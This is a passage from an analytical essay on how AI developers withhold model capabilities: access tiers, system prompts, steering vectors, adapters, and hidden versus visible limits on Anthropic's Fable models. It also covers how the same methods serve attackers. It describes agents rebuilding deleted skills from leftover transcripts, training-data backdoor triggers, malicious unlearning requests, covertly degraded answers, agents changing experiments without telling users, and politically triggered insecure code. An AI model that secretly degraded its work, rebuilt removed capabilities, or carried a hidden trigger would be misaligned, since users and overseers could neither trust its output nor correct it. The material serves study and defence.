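| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in Red-approved organisations | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
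| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

The table combines two ways of withholding a capability. With GPT-6.2 Astra, everyone uses the same model, and approved users get looser safeguards, much as with Fable and Mythos. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model that most customers can't use. OpenAI writes in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. Tricking a classifier doesn't give outsiders access to a model they aren't offered, although the general models may have many of the same skills.

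OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how OpenAI vets applicants. An organisation submits a form, an outside firm verifies the business, and OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. Individuals can apply only for Blue. After approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, and changes take 10 to 15 minutes to take effect. Customers can't pass the access on to their own users. These rules guard against careless sharing, but a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account could still misuse the access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses by default.

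The guide suggests checking that access works by asking the model for a demonstration exploit for a known security hole in React, a common tool for building websites. It warns that a refusal doesn't prove that access is missing, since the cause might be a wrong setting, an old key or a rule that applies even to approved users. So even a paying, vetted customer can't always tell from a refusal which control caused it.

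### Changing the prompt

An owner can also withhold a capability by adding instructions to the system prompt (the hidden text that precedes a conversation) or by rewriting the user's request before the model receives it. Both methods change only the model's input, so stopping them restores the original behaviour in the next conversation.

Anthropic's safety tests suggest that a system prompt can change a model's behaviour substantially. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 96% of the time with the prompt that Anthropic uses in its chat app. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and 6 points. The prompt also increased refusals on a broader set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, from 0.01% to 0.49%. These tests measured the model's judgement rather than a skill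 like exploit writing, where users have more reason to try to talk the model out of following its instructions.

A prompt is a weak way to withhold a dangerous skill, because the model can still do everything it could do before. It also protects only the products that include it. Developers who use Anthropic's API get the 58% model unless they write a comparable prompt of their own, which Anthropic encourages them to do.

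### Steering vectors

A steering vector acts inside the network while it runs. To build one, an owner typically collects the model's internal representations of two sets of text, such as exploit code and ordinary code, and subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly corresponds to "this is about exploits". At a chosen layer, the server then replaces each representation h with

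h′ = h + αv

A negative α pushes the model away from the subject. Another version removes whatever part of h lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number has gone and the second hasn't changed. Real representations have thousands of numbers, and the direction rarely contains only what the owner wants to remove. If ordinary debugging and exploit writing both use it, both get worse.

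Setting α to zero restores the original model at the next token, and the server can use a different value for each user. The owner can also lower performance gradually, which isn't possible with a refusal. If α is too small, the model keeps the skill, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. There may be no value that removes exploit writing but leaves debugging intact. Someone who steals the weights can leave the vector out.

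Steering can change how a large model behaves. Anthropic used it on Mythos 5 to suppress the model's awareness that a grader would score its work, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. This research test provides little evidence about whether steering can reliably withhold a skill. Anthropic listed steering vectors, altered prompts and small amounts of fine-tuning as methods for the first, hidden version of its AI development filter. It replaced that version with a visible fallback within 48 hours.

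### Switchable adapters

The low-rank adapters that Roland and colleagues tested as an alternative to GRAM can also take a skill away. In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W. An adapter adds a second path:

output = Wx + s · B(Ax)

A and B are much smaller tables, and s scales their effect. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. The owner freezes W and trains A and B, perhaps with one of the unlearning losses described earlier, so that the model fails at target tasks while the adapter is on. Setting s to zero restores the original model exactly. A server can keep several adapters in memory and choose one for each request.

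An adapter can learn a more complicated change than a steering vector can produce, such as making the model fail at exploits but not at similar-looking debugging. But it needs training data and a training run, and it can fail in the same ways as other unlearning methods.

Putting a restricted skill in an adapter is safer than using an adapter to suppress it. If a bug leaves a suppressing adapter off, every user gets the full model. If the adapter contains the skill and the shared model never learned it, the same bug only deprives approved users of the skill. Switching off a GRAM module has the same advantage, except for any part of the skill that the core has learned. An owner who can plan ahead should therefore put the dangerous skill in the removable part, but one who discovers the skill in a finished model can only add something to suppress it.

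### Agents that rebuild deleted skills

A simpler way to withhold abilities from an agent is to remove its tools or stored skills, which are saved instructions and scripts for particular jobs, because much of what it can do depends on them. Disabling web search, for example, would stop an agent from looking up what the owner filtered out of its training data. Removing or restoring a tool takes effect at once. But an agent that can still read files and write code may be able to make a replacement for a tool that was removed.

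*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can regain a skill that has been removed. Suppose a company deletes an agent's script for scanning networks and removes it from the list of available skills. If a transcript from last week still contains the commands, the agent can read it, summarise the steps, write a new script and register that script as a tool. Each step looks harmless, and the agent recovers the skill without any change to its weights.

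The OBLIVION defence first searches places such as the agent's files, transcripts, memory and tool descriptions for remnants of the deleted skill, and deletes or disables them together. Since this search may miss something, a guard then tracks information through the agent's work. It labels anything that comes from a remnant, including summaries and drafts made from labelled material. The agent may read and summarise labelled material, but the guard intervenes when that material is about to become something lasting or usable, such as a saved script or a registered tool.

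The main test had 160 cases, of which 88 were attempts to rebuild a deleted skill. With no defence, all 88 succeeded. An earlier version of the guard with fixed rules reduced the success rate to 75%. OBLIVION reduced it to 11.4%, or ten attacks, and still passed all 64 ordinary tasks. Of the rival defences, Task Shield stopped every attack but failed all 64 ordinary tasks. ClawGuard passed the ordinary tasks but let 45.5% of the attacks through.

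The 100% success rate without a defence shows that agents can rebuild skills this way, but it doesn't measure how often they would. Shan and colleagues built the remnants and the route to the rebuilt skill into each attack case, and the tools only simulated dangerous effects. They also ran a version in which a DeepSeek model wrote the agent's responses, but fixed programs still determined the scores.

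A more serious doubt about the defence's score is that it seems to count a logged step as a defeated attack. The guard can either block a step or log it and let it continue. If the reported rates are shares of all 160 cases, the guard blocked 13 and logged 73, yet the paper counts 78 attacks as stopped. In a second test, with 30 attacks and 10 ordinary tasks, OBLIVION blocked nothing and logged 24 cases, but was credited with stopping 24 attacks. Shan and colleagues do say that logging isn't enforcement, and they leave open how a real system should act on the logs. Blocking every logged step would probably also block more legitimate work.

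These defences lower performance on some harmless tasks. On 128 such tasks, chosen because they resemble rebuilding a skill, the pass rate was 84.4% with no defence, 74.2% with OBLIVION, and 18.8% with a more aggressive combination of deletion and blocking.

Shan and colleagues treat the ten remaining attacks as examples to base future rules on. An owner could avoid some of them by restarting the agent in a clean workspace, but the agent would lose its useful notes. Restarting wouldn't help if the model can write the missing script from its own knowledge, as a strong coding model often can.

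## Deciding what to tell users

An owner who withholds a capability also has to decide what to tell users. The owner can notify users whenever a filter diverts a request, but a steering vector or an altered prompt can weaken an answer with no visible sign. If the limit was built in during training, the owner has nothing to announce when a user runs into it, because the model lacks the skill. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic's limits on AI development work went from hidden to visible to partly built in, and each stage led to an argument about disclosure.

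### Two days of hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a launch announcement and a 319-page system card. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8, but did not mention the restriction on work towards building frontier language models. That restriction appeared only in the system card, in a passage Anthropic has since replaced. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage.

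The passage covered requests about pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The company expected the affected requests, about 0.03% of traffic, to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It didn't say how much worse the answers would be.

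Anthropic justified the limit by saying that recent models can speed up their own development. It added that a technical limit would hold back the developers most willing to break its ban on building competing models. In the revised card, it concedes that it is uncertain how severe the risk is. These are all reasons for having a limit, but Anthropic gave no reason in the original passage for hiding it.

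Researchers noticed within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes him calling the approach "shockingly hostile". Earlier in the year, developers had also accused the company of quietly changing its coding tool in ways that made it worse.

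Anthropic backed down on June 10. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The next day, the company published a revised system card, in which requests about frontier model development visibly fall back to an Opus model, as cyber requests do. Dent (2026) reports in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the restriction itself stayed in place.

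Anthropic disclosed the policy behind its June safeguards on the day of the launch, though not prominently, but it concealed whether the policy applied to any given answer. Later coverage sometimes blurs this distinction. For example, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) calls the safeguards "undisclosed".

### The case for hiding a limit

A notice helps people who want to get round a filter. Each time they reword a request, they learn whether the new wording passed, and can keep trying until one does. An owner who expects this has to leave a wide safety margin, like the one Anthropic later described for its cyber classifier, and block requests that fall well short of the real target. If the filter gives no sign, an attacker learns much less from each attempt, so the owner can draw the boundary closer to the target and wrongly flag fewer people.

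Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1, and the requests the owner wants to stop score above 0.9. Attackers who can see the notices learn to rephrase those requests until they score 0.7, so the owner lowers the threshold to 0.7. If a million requests include 200 harmless ones that score above 0.9 and another 2,000 between 0.7 and 0.9, the visible filter wrongly flags 2,200 requests, while the hidden one, with its threshold still at 0.9, wrongly flags 200.

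Consistent with this, Anthropic's spokesperson warned when announcing the visible version that users might get more false positives while the company adapted the classifiers to new threats.

But the harm per mistake also matters, and a hidden mistake can do much more harm than a visible one. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model. Without a notice, the researcher may spend a week and a lot of computing on bad advice about a training run before suspecting anything. In the example, the hidden filter does less harm overall only if each of its mistakes does less harm than 11 visible ones. That might be true for quick questions in a chat window, but it seems unlikely for an agent that works unattended for hours, which is how people increasingly use these models for research.

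Hiding a limit is also least effective against the organisations it is meant for. A company that trains frontier models can use its engineers and private benchmarks to compare Fable 5's answers with another model's, which a graduate student whose request the filter catches by mistake usually can't do. Once Anthropic had published the policy, every serious rival knew to check. To get the full benefit of secrecy, Anthropic would have had to hide the policy too, which would have been much harder to defend.

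The software engineer Addy Osmani suggests a compromise. He accepts that Anthropic can't publish how its filter for machine-learning work operates, because people would use the details to attack it, but he asks for "a simple signal when a request was handled differently". The signal would answer most of the objections to the June policy, but not the argument about probing, because a signal on each request is what an attacker needs to probe the filter. An owner who adopts this compromise accepts a less precise filter so that users know when their requests are handled differently.

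### What a bad answer means

Every model sometimes gives bad answers for ordinary reasons. A hidden limit adds another possible cause, and users can't tell the two apart.

Anthropic's estimates give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose Fable 5 gave bad answers to 5% of ordinary requests and to every request affected by the limit. If the limit affected 0.03% of a user's requests, it would cause only about 0.6% of that user's bad answers. But Anthropic expected nearly all of the effect to fall on fewer than one organisation in a thousand. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests and cause roughly 90% of their bad answers. They probably used the model more than average, which would lower both figures, but the contrast would still be large.

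Nobody outside Anthropic knew which group they were in, so an engineer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether to improve the prompt or switch suppliers. Dent reports that researchers also worried about paying for a model that wasn't doing what they expected, and Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens.

The problem is worse for people who measure models. If an outside evaluator tests Fable 5's skill at AI research through the API, a hidden limit makes the score depend on how often the filter acts as well as on what the model can do. A low score might then reassure the evaluator about a model that could speed up AI research considerably without the filter. A hidden limit can also distort ordinary experiments. Suppose a researcher has Claude write the code for a new training method and for the standard method it should beat. If the limit weakens only one of the two programs, the comparison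 is biased, and the published result may be wrong.

One risk that Anthropic assesses in the system card is that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers that use it. If engineers at another company noticed that the code Claude wrote for training models was subtly worse than its other work, they couldn't tell whether the model had developed a harmful tendency or Anthropic had secretly limited its help with this kind of research. They might dismiss real sabotage as company policy. The first edition of the card had a footnote in this passage about the alignment of models that had the hidden safeguards. Anthropic deleted the footnote as no longer relevant when it made the limit visible.

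### Handicapping a rival

Some of the June critics objected to the restriction itself, and notifying users doesn't address that objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting its own staff use its best model for frontier research while restricting others. He argued that the frontier would advance anyway and that power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that a model helping with Alzheimer's research would now become "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part".

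Neyshabur's complaint depends on how accurate the filter is. Anthropic meant it to catch only work on frontier language models and expected most AI research to be unaffected. Howard's complaint is harder to answer because it holds even if the filter makes no mistakes. Anthropic could reply that it has better safeguards than its rivals, but it would be judging itself, a little over a week after filing confidentially to go public. In a system card heading, Anthropic still calls the first version "competitive use safeguards".

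Disclosure makes the restriction closer to an ordinary refusal to supply a competitor, who can then buy elsewhere. If the supplier secretly sells deliberately worse answers at the normal price, the competitor keeps paying for them and relying on them. Doing so also sets a precedent that other suppliers could follow with weaker reasons. With a visible fallback, Anthropic can still favour itself, but rivals can see this and plan around it.

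### Moving the limit into training

Anthropic built much of the limit into the weights of Fable 5.2, released on November 9. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which the company said that while training the model it "took steps to limit advances" in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Its two examples were improving the architecture of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on AI chips. Faster kernels make every training run cheaper. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas.

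This limit is milder than the one in June. Customers could already use Opus 5.5, so the training only withheld an improvement. In June, the answers could have been worse than an older model's, and users had no way to know.

A limit in the weights also applies to more people than a filter does. Since Anthropic uses one model for both Fable and Mythos, a vetted customer who gets Mythos 5.2 with looser cyber safeguards still gets only Opus 5.5's skill at kernels. The same is true of anyone who steals the weights. Nobody gets a worse answer because a classifier misread an innocent question. But Anthropic can't lift the limit for a university group it trusts, as it could with a filter. The change also doesn't fully answer Howard, unless Anthropic's own researchers work with the same limited model.

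The company said it had made sure that the training did not affect related abilities, including agentic coding, hardware development and traditional machine-learning research. This claim about retained tasks is hard to meet, because optimising a kernel is a form of coding and improving a language model's architecture is a form of machine-learning research. Removing one skill often damages related ones, and Proud and Fram damaged Bash when they tried to remove Perl. Holding back an improvement may do less damage than removing an existing skill, but it is just as hard to separate the targeted skill from related ones.

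Anthropic also stated that it does not alter these capabilities while serving the model, which directly addresses the June episode. The company makes an exception, which it says is described in Section 1.5 of the new system card. For a small set of topics, such as writing kernels for certain unusual chips, requests still fall back to Opus 5, and users can see when this happens. This is compatible with the statement, because a fallback openly replaces the model without changing its abilities. But Opus 5 is older than Opus 5.5, so on those topics users may get less than the level of capability that Anthropic declared for the rest.

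### The sabotage allegations

Two weeks after the release, users began to accuse Claude of deliberately spoiling their machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the accusations to a post on X on November 24. On November 27, a developer who posts as Astropulse described a test on their own project, comparing a model whose training Claude had overseen for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. The developer also had Gemini audit other projects, and it reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow down their tools. A discussion of the claims on the forum Hacker News passed 600 points.

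Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on X that night that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said Claude makes mistakes that other agents can find, but that this isn't sabotage. He acknowledged that the hidden safeguards in Fable 5's first two days were an error. Levytam reports that Anthropic blamed some of the recent cases on an overly cautious model. As of November 28, Anthropic had not issued a formal statement.

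The users' evidence is weak. Two agents given the same project will choose different settings, and one bad choice, such as a learning rate that is too low, can make a run several times slower. With only one run per agent, the comparison can't distinguish a handicap from bad luck. An audit by a second model also proves little, because any program contains decisions that make it slower than it could be, and a model asked to look for them will find some. A fairer audit would mix Claude's code with code from other agents, hide who wrote what, and count how often the auditor suspects each agent's code. Breunig had yet to see anyone publish full logs or an experiment that others could repeat.

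Some people also confronted Claude and got an apology. Breunig gives little weight to that, because a model will usually apologise to an angry user even when its work was good.

He offers a more ordinary explanation. Companies now train agents to work without constantly asking for approval, so the agents make many choices that the user never sees. While running unusual experiments, he found that a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without telling him. He then instructed it to change one thing at a time, which largely solved the problem. He has had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models whose guardrails had been removed. A deliberate handicap in Claude would not explain those cases, and clearer instructions would be unlikely to remove it.

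The complaints may not all have the same cause. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that they cover a range of uses besides AI research. Excessive caution could explain why an agent balks at a task that involves privacy or copyright, but it explains a slow training run less well. For research tasks, Anthropic's own tests may point to a better explanation. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites the system card as saying that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who saw this behaviour could easily suspect a hidden restriction.

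Breunig mentions a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. That fits the limit Anthropic announced if Opus 5.5 also does badly on the benchmark. If Opus 5.5 does much better, either the training weakened Fable 5.2 more than Anthropic said or something else is lowering its score. Users could run the same check on their own work by giving both Claude models the same kernel problem several times. This would be a better test than anything the accusers have published so far.

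Ordinary mistakes and the announced limit seem enough to explain the public evidence, but that evidence can't rule out a hidden limit. Outsiders have to take on trust both Arbus's denial that Anthropic trains Claude to sabotage work and the statement that nothing changes while the model is being served. They can detect some hidden limits with statistical tests, but not with screenshots of disappointing sessions. If Anthropic had never hidden a limit, people would probably have taken most of these complaints for ordinary ones about an unreliable agent. Breunig concludes that "the trust is gone", despite thinking the accusations are unsubstantiated.

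### Ways of telling users

The Fable models provide examples of four forms of disclosure.

| Form | Example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | The launch post warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions | Whether a particular answer was affected |
| Notice with each request | The chat app names the model that answered | How much better the full model's answer would have been |
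| Machine-readable reason | The API reports which classifier declined the request | Which part of the request set it off |
| Declared deficiency | Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 on kernel optimisation | Which other tasks the limit affects |

A general statement is the least useful of these on its own. The one in the June system card gave every machine-learning user a reason to doubt the model's answers but did not help any of them interpret one.

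Notices work well for a person reading a chat, but a program needs a signal it can act on. Anthropic's developer guide *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", not as an error. Software that checks only for errors may therefore treat a refusal as a finished answer, so its developer has to add a check for the stop reason. If developers turn on automatic fallback, the response also shows when another model took over.

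These records are particularly useful to evaluators. If 80 of 1,000 test questions trigger a fallback, an evaluator can report the score on the other 920 separately. The score then keeps most of the meaning it would lose if the limit were hidden. Users may also want to know about a fallback for security reasons. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests on the September models, every successful attack was on the fallback model.

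The same post shows why a declared deficiency helps even when a system already gives notices. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export ban, many users were sure it had got worse. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table and explained the gap in a footnote. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, Fable scored 5.1 points lower because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Customers could see that gap before buying, and even a single benchmark, though only a rough guide to their own work, is much more informative than rumours.

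When a limit is set in training, only a declared deficiency gives users specific information, because no filter acts on their requests to trigger a notice. Declaring the limit also does the owner little harm, because no rewording will give Fable 5.2 a skill it never acquired. The best argument for secrecy in June, that people could use notices to find wording that gets past the filter, therefore doesn't apply.

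A good declaration would name the affected tasks, give the model's scores on them next to the comparison model's, and state whether any customers get a version without the limit. Anthropic's November announcement meets part of this standard. It names a comparison model that customers can test, and it covers Mythos as well as Fable. But it introduces kernels and model architecture with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. Someone whose agent does badly at another part of AI development, such as preparing training data, can't tell whether Anthropic limited that skill too.

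## How the same methods serve an attacker

The first version of Fable 5's limit on AI research lowered the quality of some answers and gave no sign of doing so. A backdoor can do the same. In both cases the model works normally until some condition holds, and then it does worse:

answer = f(x) when c(x) = 0, and g(x) when c(x) = 1

Here x is everything the model receives, f is its normal behaviour, g is the degraded behaviour, and c tests the condition. For Fable 5, c(x) was 1 when a request concerned frontier model development, and for a backdoor it is 1 when the attacker's trigger is present. The structure is the same whether the owner or an intruder chose the condition.

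### Where a limit ends and an attack begins

The differences between an attack and a legitimate removal lie outside the model, in whether the people who made the change had the authority to do so, whom they told, why they did it and who bears the loss.

| Case | Who causes the failure | What users know | Purpose | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fallback | Owner | The rule, and each time it applies | Preventing misuse | Users who asked, and who can go elsewhere |
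| Hidden limit | Owner | At most the rule | Preventing misuse or holding back rivals | Users who rely on the weakened answers |
| Poisoned training data | Outsider | Nothing | The attacker's own | Users and the owner |
| Malicious removal request | Outsider, using the owner's procedure | Nothing | Harming someone else | A third party with a similar task |
| Worse work for chosen users | Supplier | Nothing | Political or commercial | The chosen users |

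A company's authority to change its own weights doesn't entitle it to spoil a customer's program. The purpose of a change matters morally, but outsiders can rarely verify it. Disclosure is easier to check, and it affects who bears the loss, because users who know about a limit can take the work elsewhere. That makes disclosure the most useful dividing line in practice between legitimate removal and an attack. It helps less when the user can't easily switch, as when an army has built a model into its systems.

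### Asking an owner to forget the wrong thing

An outsider with no access to the weights can still damage a model if its owner accepts removal requests. In the attack that *Data Duplication* tested, the attacker contributes an environment that resembles the victim's, lets the owner train an agent on both, and then asks the owner to remove the attacker's environment. The attacker relies on over-unlearning, in which removal erases more than was requested, to worsen the agent's performance in the victim's environment.

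The test used grid worlds and the two removal methods from *Reinforcement Unlearning*. The figures are average rewards, so higher is better:

| | Environment removed | Victim's environment | Other training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 53.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 48.4 |
| Decremental training, exact copy | 41.4 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 43.4 |
| Decremental training, near copy | 43.6 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 43.2 |
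| Environment poisoning, exact copy | 40.3 | 41.5 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| Environment poisoning, near copy | 42.1 | 48.7 | 53.5 | 45.3 |
| Retraining from scratch | 52.1 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 44.1 |

With an exact copy, the agent lost more than a fifth of its reward in the victim's environment, and with a near copy it lost about a tenth. Its reward in the other training environments hardly changed, so the attack was well targeted. The loss from a near copy was modest, though, and similar to the drop in an environment the agent had never seen, where its reward also fell after retraining.

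The obvious defence is for the owner to screen requests by comparing each environment with the ones they mean to keep. This catches exact copies easily, but near copies are harder to catch because the attacker makes them look as different as possible while keeping the agent's reward about the same. The grid-world tests don't show how often near copies got past screening, but they did in a related test of federated learning, where many participants train one model together. The attacker sent back near copies of the shared model and later asked the server to remove those contributions. Even with screening in place, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98% to 43%.

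An owner who detects a copy still has to decide what to do, and removing both environments completes the attack. When *Data Duplication* tested this, the reward in the victim's environment fell to between 42 and 43. Retraining from scratch protected the victim when the agent used the Deep Q-Network, but with another learning algorithm, the reward in the victim's environment still fell to 42.5.

A better defence is a regression test, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did. Before releasing the edited agent, the owner can run it in the retained environments closest to the removed one and cancel the release if performance drops. This works well here because the owner already has the victim's environment. But the owner can't tell from the test whether the request was malicious. Two customers may happen to have similar buildings, and the owner may have a legal duty to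 honour one customer's request and a contract to serve the other.

An attacker may also want to embarrass the owner. The retrained agent still earned 52.1 in the environment that the owner had removed, so an attacker who had requested the removal could cite that score to accuse the owner of never carrying it out. The agent's behaviour appears to support the accusation, so the owner can answer it only with records of the removal.

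### Planting a failure through training data

Someone who can add text to a model's training data can plant a failure directly, and doesn't need much text to do it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

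If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant, a larger training set gives little protection. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. However, a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Writing subtly flawed code only under certain conditions may take more examples to teach. The attacker's documents also have to get past the owner's data filters, and the behaviour has to persist through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

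Finding some of the poisoned data may not be enough to remove the behaviour, which is the same problem as with the 500 exploit write-ups. To measure removal, *Data Duplication* put the same trigger into two matching sets of images and trained a classifier on both. The trigger worked 99.98% of the time. After retraining without one of the sets, it still worked 99.96% of the time, because the other set contained the same trigger.

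Owners can record where each document came from, remove near-duplicates and sign each version of the dataset and the model. A digital signature is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file, so an intruder can't swap in other weights unnoticed after approval. But a signature doesn't show that the approved version was clean, because a model trained on poisoned data can be signed too.

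Regression tests can easily miss a failure that only a rare trigger causes. If the trigger is present in one of 10,000 test questions and the model always fails on it, the average score falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. A staged rollout, in which a small share of users get a new version first, catches common failures, but an attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger. Inspecting the weights may not help either, since researchers have designed backdoors meant to be undetectable by such inspection.

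### Adding a behaviour during unlearning

An employee or contractor who performs the unlearning has a more direct opportunity, because the owner expects that person to change the weights. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, study what else such a change can do. They start from RMU, the method that scrambles representations, and replace its random direction with one that stands for a concept, such as refusal or positive sentiment. Their loss on the target text is

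E[‖h(t) − (h₀(t) + k·v)‖²]

where h(t) and h₀(t) are the new and original representations, as before, v is the concept's direction and k sets the strength. The term for harmless text is the same as in RMU. A variant removes the part of h₀(t) that lies along v instead of adding to it. The arithmetic is the same as for a steering vector, except that training builds the shift into the weights.

The hazardous knowledge became much harder to get at, as intended, but the models also changed in ways that had nothing to do with it:

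| Model | Direction | WMDP | MMLU | Side behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None (original) | 54.4% | 58.4% | Recognises 82.5% of negative reviews |
| | Random, added | 25.4% | 55.8% | Recognises 77.1% |
| | Positive sentiment, added | 26.5% | 54.8% | Recognises 43.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original) | 58.7% | 63.8% | Refuses 3.8% of harmless requests |
| | Random, added | 34.0% | 62.7% | Refuses 4.8% |
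| | Refusal, added | 31.8% | 62.5% | Refuses 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original) | 58.7% | 63.8% | Refuses 98.1% of harmful requests |
| | Refusal, removed | 38.4% | 55.1% | Refuses 1.9% |

An owner who looked only at WMDP and MMLU scores would have little reason to prefer the random direction to the sentiment or refusal direction. But the sentiment model misjudges most negative reviews, and the refusal model refuses every harmless request. The refusal model can still do well on MMLU, probably because a multiple-choice test can score the options without asking for a written reply. Stripping out refusals worked less well, because it lowered the MMLU score by nearly nine points and left more of the hazardous knowledge.

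These side behaviours appeared on ordinary requests, so they aren't backdoors in the strict sense, and a broader regression test would have caught them. The danger is that someone using Dang and colleagues' training method could hide an unrequested change by delivering it in the same file as the removal the owner ordered. When Dang and colleagues instead applied concept directions to the running model without retraining it, its truthfulness changed but it didn't unlearn selectively.

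One recommendation is that, before deployment, owners document and review the texts to be forgotten, the texts to be retained and the target concept. Requiring two people to approve would make that review harder to skip. The second person should run the recorded procedure independently and compare the results, because a list of 4,096 numbers looks random to anyone reading it.

A simple calculation can expose a false claim that the direction is random. Dang and colleagues prove that a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given concept. If both directions have length 1 and d dimensions, the chance that their dot product exceeds ε in size is at most

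2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that a random direction overlaps a given direction by more than 0.1 is less than three in a billion. A reviewer who measures an overlap of 0.3 with the refusal direction can be confident that somebody chose it. This check covers only concepts the reviewer thinks to test. Generating the direction from a random number that neither the reviewer nor the person supplying the direction controls would be safer. Even then, someone could influence the model through the choice of training texts, and two colluding employees could approve anything.

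### Worse code for disfavoured groups

A supplier can change its own model without tricking anyone, so customers have to judge the model by what it produces. The best-known case concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reported that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain politically sensitive groups or places.

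CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's model 50 programming tasks and varied only a remark about who the code was for. With no such remark, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same study, so DeepSeek's ordinary code was comparable. When the remark described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, an increase of about eight percentage points, or almost 50% in the relative terms CrowdStrike uses. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always complied.

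The researchers ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or API, so no outside filter can explain the results. In some cases, the model's written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code before it refused, so it clearly had the ability to write it.

The figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Each combination of remarks produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is about 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike tried 120 combinations, and chance alone could easily produce one or two gaps of that size. The stronger evidence is that remarks about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, though the company doesn't report margins of error or say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human on whether the code was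 vulnerable in 91% of the 85 cases checked.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen similar effects, which they call emergent misalignment, when training a model on one kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in other ways.

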